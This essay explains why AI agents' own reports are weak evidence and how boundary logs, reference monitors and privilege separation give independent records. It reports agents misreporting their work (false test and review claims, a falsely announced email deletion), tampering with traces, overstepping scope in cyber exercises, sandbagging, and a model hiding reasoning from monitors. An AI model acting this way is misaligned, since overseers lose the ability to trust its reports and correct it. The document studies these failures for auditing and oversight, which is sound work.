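# Recording what AI agents do at infrastructure boundaries instead of relying on their own reports

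## What agents do, and the two kinds of record of it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Agents edit code, query databases, send email and make payments, often with nobody watching. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company then has to establish what happened, whether it broke policy and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that with most deployed systems, nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

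An investigator can use the agent's own account of its work or the records that the surrounding software made as the work passed through it. These two kinds of record differ in value as evidence because of how agents act.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or a network connection; according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A program called the *harness* sends the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of the session.

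*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the server that runs the model. The reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is only text in a fixed format. For a shell command, it contains the tool's name, the command and working directory as arguments, and an identifier. The harness reads the call, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

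The loop stops when the model answers with a message and no tool call. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it changed on the machine, yet every turn ends with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The harness shows that message to the user. No step in the loop he describes compares the message with the earlier tool outputs.

Many tool calls run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, but some run elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the customer's application runs from tools that Anthropic's servers run, such as web search and web fetch. When Anthropic's servers run a tool, the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's program receives anything. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),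 a common standard for attaching outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits. The operator of the machine that runs a tool is best placed to record what the tool did.

### A running example

In an invented example that later sections return to, a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a library in a software project. The agent works in a sandbox for some minutes and ends with the message "ran all 214 tests, all passed, contacted only the package index". The package index is the public server from which the project downloads its libraries. In fact, the agent ran 180 tests and excluded 34 that failed, and a build script it started fetched a file from a second host.

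Every claim in the message is false, but the message is not necessarily deceitful, because the model may never have received any text that mentioned the second host. Real agents produce similar reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which agents overstated what their work had achieved, and *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any.

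At each stage of the loop, some component can record what happened. The table follows the example through these stages and includes two components not mentioned so far. A *tool gateway* is a service between the agent and its tools that receives each call, decides whether to allow it, forwards it if allowed, and logs it. A *network proxy* is a service that the sandbox's outgoing traffic must pass through.

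| Where | What passes there | Who writes the record | What it would hold in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's server | Prompts and replies | The provider | The test command the model asked for, the test output that the harness sent back, the closing message |
| Harness | Calls, results, messages | The harness | Much the same, in whatever form and completeness the harness saves it |
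| System beneath the sandbox | Processes and file changes | The operator of the host machine | The test command with its exclusion option, its exit code, the build script and the download it started |
| Tool gateway | Calls to outside tools | The operator of the gateway | Any call that submits the finished change to a code-hosting service; nothing about commands inside the sandbox |
| Network proxy | Outgoing connections | The operator of the proxy | Connections to the package index and to the second host |
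| Second host | Requests from outside | The owner of that host | One download, at a certain time, from the sandbox's address |

### Self-reports and boundary records

A *self-report* is any statement by the model about its own actions or reasons. Self-reports include the closing message, progress summaries, entries the model writes into a log file, and the *reasoning trace*, which is the text a model generates before it acts or answers (also called its chain of thought). *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, classes the reasoning trace as something the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind the output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. The survey also sorts the links in a record by origin. The runtime emits some of them, a person or another model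 infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest about itself. The survey rates declared links the weakest. The next section covers the evidence on how weak they are in practice.

A *boundary record* is a record of an action, made by a component that the action must pass through and that the agent cannot alter. Even a very detailed log can fail both conditions. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces the public methods of an agent program with wrappers. Each wrapper logs when a call starts, whether it completes or fails, and how long it takes. The package also extracts reasoning text from the model's replies and patches common libraries so that they log web requests and database queries. This gives a developer hunting a bug more detail than a network proxy could. But the wrappers run in the same process as the agent program, so code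 running there with the same rights could remove them. A separate program started by the agent would also bypass the patched libraries.

The harness complicates this division because it is neither the model nor an outside witness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept just an append-only log that the runtime itself wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing file and line, and a model from a different vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The paper's title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

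### An authentic copy of a false statement

A record is *authentic* if it preserves exactly what its writer wrote, and *true* if the events it describes took place. In the running example, the model provider's server could keep a perfect copy of the closing message, with a signature and a trusted timestamp. The copy would prove that the model wrote "ran all 214 tests" but nothing about the tests. It is a boundary record of the model writing the message, but the message's content is still a self-report.

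Dai and colleagues showed by experiment that a record can be false even if nobody has altered it since it was written. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness. Each entry in the chain carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. They then made the harness falsify the record as it wrote. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

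The next test was harder because the falsehood entered the loop earlier. On 14 runs, a small program changed any failing test result to a pass, so both the model and the harness's record received the false version. Dai and colleagues kept their own outside log of the traffic between harness and model, but it accurately copied the false result and misled a model they asked to examine the run. They had also logged the processes in the sandbox, including each exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit codes revealed the change on all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite, with no false alarms on 14 control runs. The numbers are small, and the experiment tested only one kind of falsehood. Still, it shows why a log of model traffic, however well protected, cannot replace a log of what the machine did, since it records only what the harness and model sent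 each other.

A proxy entry for the second host can be authentic and true without showing what the file was for. The distance between the low-level events in a record and the purpose of the action they made up is called the *semantic gap*. A self-report may be the only source for that purpose.

### Where the transcript belongs

The *transcript* is the stored sequence of a session's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Some of this material is stronger evidence than the rest. In the example, the transcript would contain both the closing message, with its figure of 214 tests, and the test program's own earlier output, with a figure of 180, so a reader could check one against the other. Whether the transcript as a whole counts as independent of the agent depends on where it is stored and who can write to it.

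When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a user's computer, it writes transcripts as plain text files under the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the operating system's file permissions protect these files, the program deletes them after 30 days by default, and a setting stops it from writing them at all. If the agent's commands run with that user's rights and no sandbox rule blocks them, the agent could edit or delete the transcript of its own session, so the transcript offers little more assurance than the model's own report.

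According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's hosted service first kept the session log, harness and sandbox in a single container, so the session was lost if the container failed. The engineers later separated them, and the harness now writes each event to an append-only log outside both the harness and the sandbox. They did this so that sessions would survive crashes, but it also changes the log's value as evidence. Commands run inside the sandbox cannot reach the log unless they escape the sandbox, so the transcript becomes a boundary record of the calls that passed through the harness.

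The harness's record is still its own account, and a harness can leave things out unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. Such refusals, and refusals over arguments the harness rejects, left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, though each record appeared complete. A harness may also replace the earlier conversation with a shorter version once the prompt grows too long, and the original messages survive only if the harness has stored them elsewhere.

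Claude Code can leave both kinds of record. When it runs in Anthropic's cloud instead of on a laptop, all outgoing traffic passes through a security proxy for audit logging, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. In the invented case, the proxy's log would show the second host even if the transcript did not.

### Three questions to ask of any log

What a log can prove depends on which events it could record, who could change it, and how anyone would notice a gap. Labels such as "audit trail" or "session log" are a poor guide to these.

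A log's contents depend on which events reach the component that writes it and how much of each event that component keeps. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They call such an action covered but not recoverable, because it appears in the log but nobody can reconstruct it. Similarly, the proxy log in the running example can establish which hosts the sandbox contacted but not how many tests ran. For that, an investigator needs the command line or the test program's output.

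In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and the writer of each record. In their constructed example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and three records bear on whether a person had approved each email: the agent's own log, the approval server's log and the mail gateway's delivery log. Agreement among these records is useful evidence because three different parties wrote them, but it would show almost nothing if the agent could edit all three. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) goes further and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". Keeping a record's writer outside the agent's control requires a deliberate division of rights, which a later section describes.

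Gaps are the hardest of the three to deal with because an omission leaves nothing to look at. A missing entry may mean that the event did not occur or that nothing recorded it, and Nian and colleagues treat telling the two apart as an open measurement problem. In the constructed email case, the agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The signature cannot reveal the fourth because it covers only the entries in the log. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that reads only the agent's log can never soundly conclude that every action complied with policy, assuming that the agent's side may omit actions but does not invent them. A history in which every action complied leaves the same log as a history with the same actions plus a forbidden one that the agent's side left out, so the rule must return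 the same verdict for both.

An agent's log can be checked against a second record that the agent's side does not write, by looking for entries in each that are missing from the other. Any discrepancy still needs interpreting. If the second record shows an email that the log lacks, for example, a person using the same account might have sent it. A recorder can also show when its own recording was interrupted. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that signs every call for which an agent needs a credential and also emits a signed heartbeat, a regular message whose absence reveals an interruption. An administrator can still switch the component off, but doing so leaves a provable gap. Local actions such as file edits need no credential and do not pass through the component, so it marks any entry about them as reported by the runtime.

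The answers to these questions differ between the claims in the invented report. "Contacted only the package index" is a claim that something did not happen, namely contact with any other host. A single authentic proxy entry for the second host refutes it. To support it, an investigator would need a log from a point that every outgoing connection had to pass through, with no interruption during the session. Even that log would be incomplete if the agent had a web-fetch tool that ran on the model provider's servers, because those requests would never cross the sandbox's network.

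## What a model's own account is worth as evidence

In the running example, the model's prompt for its closing message included the test program's output, with the correct figure of 180 tests. Models often have the information for an accurate report and still write a false one. Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens in closing messages. The notes a model writes while working and its reasoning trace can also go wrong in other ways.

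### Closing messages

A model writes a closing message like any other text, by generating one word fragment, or *token*, at a time based on the text before it. Tool outputs in the prompt influence the message but do not determine it. "I reviewed every file" is a plausible ending to a file review whether or not the agent opened every file.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve current models on five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The files fitted within every model's context window, so lack of room could not explain a skipped file. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool output. By this lenient standard, the agents still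 missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Models misreported their incomplete reviews in different ways. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read everything in 59% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made that claim in about 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%. All five tasks were file reviews, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. For evidence from ordinary use, Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2026), who looked for misaligned behaviour in 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned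 episodes.

Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which report back. The main model may then repeat claims in its closing message about work it never observed. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When they required agents to delegate, the agents covered more files, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

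Customer-service agents show a similar pattern. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on a benchmark where agents change bookings, issue refunds or fix phones, and a program checks the final state of the database. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. The figure was 3% in failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can verify the result, though Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause.

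Asking another model to read the transcript did not help much. None of the model judges that Advani tried scored above 0.65 on these tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to judge a task complete when the transcript ended with confident language.

### The deleted email that was still in the mailbox

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts instead of the simulated customers and planted defects that benchmarks use. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, stored memory and tools. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, a ProtonMail email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted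 with the agents and tried to make them fail.

One researcher, who was not the owner of an agent called Ash, asked it to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept pressing, it raised the option of resetting its whole email setup, which she approved twice. Ash then wiped the mail program's setup on its own machine, announced "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on ProtonMail's website and found the email still there.

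Ash's report was partly true: the reset had taken place, and a log of the commands on Ash's machine would have confirmed it. But the claim about the email concerned a server that the reset did not touch. The reset had also removed Ash's means of checking that claim, so only the provider's mailbox could show whether it was true.

The false claim then spread. The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". Another agent accepted the deletion as fact and put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* notes the general problem that later decisions build on an agent's flawed record of its own results.

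Other agents in the study gave reports that were more incomplete than false. When asked to watch a file for changes, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared "Setup Complete". Someone asked an agent called Jarvis for everything from a twelve-hour window, and it listed six emails. When the same person asked it to cross-check, it listed 18 conversations.

Shapira and colleagues selected these cases to show that such failures occur and do not estimate how often they do. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. Neither point weakens the email case as an example of a sincere-sounding report that the provider's own data contradicted.

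### Notes and log entries that the model writes

When a harness shortens the earlier part of a long session, the model can no longer use what the harness omits. Just before this happens, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files. The model therefore chooses what to keep from the session, and it later reads its own selection as input.

Suppose the agent in the running example had saved the note "tests pass" and the compression had then removed the test output that contradicted it. A closing message based on the note would be false, even though the model had accurately repeated what remained in its prompt. Asking the model again would not correct the error, because the test output would still be missing.

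The memory files include daily logs that OpenClaw describes as append-only. But Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can modify all of these files, including its own operating instructions. "Append-only" describes how the agent should use the log, but doesn't prevent it from changing earlier entries.

A log entry can also be the agent's own report, even if it looks more official than a chat message. Advani studied a second benchmark, AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks in simulated payment, shopping and email apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a status field in a supervisor's database, and separate tests check whether the apps changed as the task required. Under two of the four agent designs, agents always entered "success", whatever the result. Under the other two, agents filled in the field in 1,879 failed runs and entered "success" in 1,425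 of them (75.8%).

These runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. The design of the field still matters, because an auditor who finds a column of "success" values in a database needs to know whether a program computed them from the state of the apps or a model wrote them.

The same doubt applies to session records that the harness writes, if the agent can access them. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the ten model and harness pairs tested in September altered session records they could access. A later section covers altered transcripts in an incident at OpenAI.

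### Reasoning traces

Each token of a reasoning trace becomes input for the next. When a problem is too long to solve in one step, the model has to write intermediate results somewhere in the text, so the trace can be informative. But the text doesn't record the network's internal computation for each token, so a model can reach an answer one way and write a justification that describes another.

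Researchers distinguish between the faithfulness and the monitorability of a reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as *faithful* if its steps correspond to the mechanisms that actually produced the answer. *Monitorability* is a more practical property: whether a reader can use the trace to detect misbehaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that whenever a model carries out a harmful action that needs reasoning, the incriminating reasoning appears in the trace in readable form. A trace that is too incomplete to explain an answer fully may still contain a sentence that reveals a harmful plan.

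Nobody can yet read a model's internal mechanisms well enough to check faithfulness directly, so researchers test it through behaviour. They may plant a hint in the prompt and, if the answer shifts towards it, check whether the trace mentions the hint. They may also change the trace itself, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably did not depend on the altered part.

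By 2025 the results of such tests were mixed. As Smyth and colleagues note, Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 showed that traces can omit what drove an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls the ability to monitor traces a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

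### The decline that OpenAI reported in September 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, stated that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the company's earlier model. The supporting evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the standard tests, a monitor model judges what the tested model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. The testers then compare that judgement with the known facts.

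Monitors that read only the reasoning trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that often left out the evidence the monitors needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It persisted in a test that added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In some coding tasks, Astra described a rule-breaking workaround in its traces as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly described it as a way around a constraint. According to OpenAI, Astra's wording does not necessarily indicate deliberate concealment.

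A second change is that Astra is much better than earlier leading models at shaping its trace on request. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this. It called the finding good news, since a model that cannot follow instructions about its trace may also be unable to disguise it. The testers asked models to solve problems while obeying a rule about the trace, such as avoiding certain words. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

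Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that Astra, working this way, can solve mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes about half the time. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can take a wider range of actions without writing reasoning that a monitor could read.

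These abilities affected monitoring in tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave. In one test, Astra wrote a much shorter trace when told that a monitor was reading it, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning text. OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence comes from staged tests like these. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When testers added secret math problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time.

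OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on the system card, argues that a model could also use its trace for the innocuous parts of a harmful task and leave the incriminating parts unwritten. The essay compares this to a person plotting a revolution who works out train schedules in a notebook but never writes the word "revolution", so the secret police could read every page without discovering the plot. This is a real gap in OpenAI's inference, although the tests do not show how many harmful tasks can be split this way.

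The essay also objects that OpenAI relies on traces for some of its evidence that Astra behaves well. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI says it judges misalignment in this coding traffic from the reasoning trace. If Astra's traces contain less information, part of the drop could come from missing evidence instead of better conduct. This matters more for subtle acts than for conspicuous ones such as deleting stored data, which the tool calls also show.

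The cause of the decline is still unsettled. Astra makes some use of a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This allows more computation without text. OpenAI is confident that the design did not cause the increase in control over traces. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

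People outside the model's provider may not have access to the trace. In AISI's tests, the interface for users returned summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An investigator at a customer's company may therefore have to work with an incomplete set of summaries, when even the full trace is an incomplete account.

### One false line, several possible causes

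A model might write "ran all 214 tests, all passed" because it misread the output or lost its earlier context. Training could also produce this claim. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader cannot check all of the work, a confident claim of completion may score as well as actual completion. Smyth and colleagues cite Greenblatt (2026), who describes agents that optimise for "apparent success" in this way. Finally, the model could be trying to mislead the developer about the 34 excluded tests.

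Behaviour alone often cannot show why an agent made a false report. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical environments and report when they have finished. Some reported success without making any progress. The models may have misjudged the situation or may have used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the experiment could not determine which.

Telling the causes apart requires further experiments under changed conditions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 of those runs, so random slips are an unlikely explanation, though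 the log of a single run could not have shown this.

An independent record can still establish that a statement is false without settling why the model produced it. Smyth and colleagues took this approach, comparing each report with the files the agent had opened and making no judgement about intent. For the developer in the running example, a record of 180 tests is reason enough to run the other 34, but the cause matters a great deal in deciding whether to keep using the model.

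### What only the model's account can supply

A reasoning trace can help close the semantic gap in a boundary record. In the running example, it might include a reason for the download from the second host, such as the new version of the library needing a file from its maker's server. The trace might also show that the model considered deleting the failing tests and decided to exclude them instead. A rejected plan never reaches a boundary, but a developer can learn from it what the agent might do next time.

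A model can misbehave simply by doing a job badly on purpose. For example, it might underperform in a safety test to appear less capable than it is, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI points out that sandbagging is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability by looking at the model's actions alone. Even if every tool call in the log were authentic, complete and harmless, the log would not show whether the model underperformed deliberately.

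The best direct evidence for the value of traces is a comparison that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. They gave monitors the reasoning alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, and they generally improved as traces grew longer. OpenAI repeated the tests for Astra and again found that monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning, despite the decline from Sol.

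*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering in small models with a looped design. In selected examples, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the link to a cue in the prompt that had influenced the final answer, but the answer itself omitted it. A log that kept only the answer would have lost that information.

Traces can also clarify recorded actions. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often asked the user for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Judging from a log of the exchange alone, the model could have mistaken an automatic reply for consent. In some of these cases, however, the model described the messages as automated in its trace, which makes a misunderstanding much less likely. Traces also helped Apollo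 judge its own tests. In 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, the trace showed awareness of being evaluated, so Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

A model's reasoning about an action also usually comes before the tool call, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can raise an alarm in time for someone to intervene. OpenAI runs monitors over the full record of all tool-using work by Astra, including the reasoning, and its internal system pages staff who can stop a task. A tool gateway can also block a call, but it has no access to the plan behind the call.

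Monitoring reasoning traces does not always work better than monitoring actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstructed version of its own systems and conceal the sabotage, monitors that could read the actions detected far more than monitors that read only the reasoning. A specialised monitor with access to both missed almost nothing. In one of the cases it missed, Astra redirected requests to a service that nobody monitored, and its description of the change as a permitted, narrowly limited test made the action look less suspicious.

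An investigator can therefore give much more weight to a trace that contains an incriminating plan than to one that doesn't. The plan is a lead to check against the agent's actions, and it may be the only evidence of intent. A trace without such a plan doesn't prove good conduct, and it is even weaker evidence when the model can shorten or omit its reasoning.

OpenAI lists *confessions* among the methods that could supplement reading traces. Training a model to report its own misbehaviour could reveal intentions and shortcuts that no outside log contains. But a confession is still a self-report, and its absence does not show that nothing went wrong. To reward accurate confessions in training, a developer also has to know from another source what the model did.

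## The separation of privileges that an independent log needs

A record can contradict an agent's account only if the agent could not have changed it. *Privilege separation* means dividing a system so that the part that acts has no rights over the part that records. Computer scientists worked out most of what this requires in the 1970s, when they had to protect shared computers from some of the users.

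### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Barriers around the machine were not enough, because the attacker might be a legitimate user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended that the system check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Security engineers still call this idea the *reference monitor*. An agent with a command line resembles the user in Anderson's study, since it has legitimate access and can run programs it wrote.

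Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. His counterexample was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several attempts to break into it had also succeeded.

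A reference monitor can block an action, while a recorder can only write it down. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) compare recording as a substitute for prevention to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but will damage the cabinet, so the owner will notice. They add that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the stored traces. A recorder therefore needs as much protection as a mechanism that blocks actions.

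### Applying the requirements to a recorder

*Complete mediation* is Saltzer and Schroeder's term for checking every access to every object. For a recorder, it means that every action of a given kind passes through the component that writes the log. If a developer adds logging only to an agent's file-editing tool, the log will miss changes the agent makes to the same files with a shell command. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in the access checks of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The checks belonged to individual tools, so the shell could complete a write that the file tool had refused. A recorder beneath all the tools logs a write whichever tool makes it.

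Saltzer and Schroeder extend complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If a recorder starts a few seconds after the agent, it misses the agent's first commands, and if it stops for a software update, it leaves a gap in the middle of a session. Ordinary program logs also have gaps because, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out, nothing forces each part of a program to emit log entries, so a programmer who forgets one branch creates a gap. An independent log depends on complete mediation and simplicity, two principles that *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found had "failed to thrive" in practice.

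The tamper-proof requirement rules out relying on instructions to the model. A model told to "log every command you run" may not do it, and other text in the prompt may override the rule. Nobody can verify in advance how the model will respond. Li and colleagues conclude that prompt rules fail all three of Anderson's requirements.

The size requirement applies to the *trusted computing base*, all the components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For a recorder, these include the recording program, the operating system that keeps the agent away from that program, the log store and the accounts that administer them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a small example in which one component drafts an action, another approves or refuses it, a third executes it, and a fourth audits the log. The implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and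 17 policy rules, few enough for one person to read in full, but testing still found four defects that design review had missed. The trusted computing base also includes the Python interpreter and the operating system, which are much larger than the implementation.

### Conditions for a working recorder

The recorder must run as a separate process under its own account. Two processes that share an account can usually stop each other and overwrite each other's files, so a separate process alone gives little protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. If the recorder has its own account, the operating system blocks such changes regardless of what the model outputs.

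The recorder should be able to append entries but not change or remove them. An attacker who took over the recorder could then write false entries but not change earlier ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, although an administrator can remove the mark. A log service on another machine can offer stronger protection by accepting new entries and providing no command for editing old ones. Nian and colleagues rank append-only storage just above no protection on their scale of log integrity, below hash chains and signatures, which a later section covers.

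Append-only storage can still lose entries without any attack. When Jing let two processes write to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. With eight processes, 31.32% disappeared. Jing then made each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the entry reached the disk. This stopped the losses in every test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The same system had recorded every step when actions ran one at a time, so an operator who tests with a single agent may not discover the problem until several run in parallel.

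The agent must also have no access to the recorder's settings, keys, clock or off switch. Each of these offers a way to falsify the log without editing an entry:

- **Settings.** In the running example, the proxy might have a rule that excludes traffic to known package servers from the log. If the agent could add the second host to that list, the log would never contain the download.
- **Keys.** A recorder may sign its entries so that readers can check their origin. Anyone who holds the signing key can produce false entries that pass the check.
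- **Clock.** If the agent could set the time, it could make an unapproved action appear to follow its approval. Li and colleagues gave agents a false time through a tool, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A recorder should therefore take the time from a clock that the agent cannot set, and never from a field that the agent fills in.
- **Off switch.** An agent may be able to stop a recorder indirectly, for example by filling the disk they share. The recorder needs storage of its own.

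An action should not begin until the recorder has stored an entry for it. In the running example, the recorder would write that the agent is about to run the build script, wait until the entry is on disk and then let the script start. It would add the exit code in a second entry. If the machine crashed in between, the log would contain a start without an end, and an investigator would know that the outcome was uncertain. If the recorder instead wrote its first entry after the script finished, a script that crashed the machine would leave no entry in the log.

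The system must *fail closed*, meaning that it refuses an action if the recorder cannot write the entry. This follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which makes refusal the default and requires a reason for permission. A fault in a mechanism that refuses by default tends to block legitimate requests, and users soon complain, whereas a fault in one that permits by default tends to let actions through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Only a component that the action must pass through can refuse it, so a recorder that merely observes needs another component to block the action.

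Refusal needs testing too. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, for example by making the log unwritable or corrupting the policy file, and the system failed closed in 87.5% of cases. The measured rate later dropped to 81.2%, but only because a change to the program had stopped one of the deliberate faults from taking effect, so the test had to be updated before its result was valid again.

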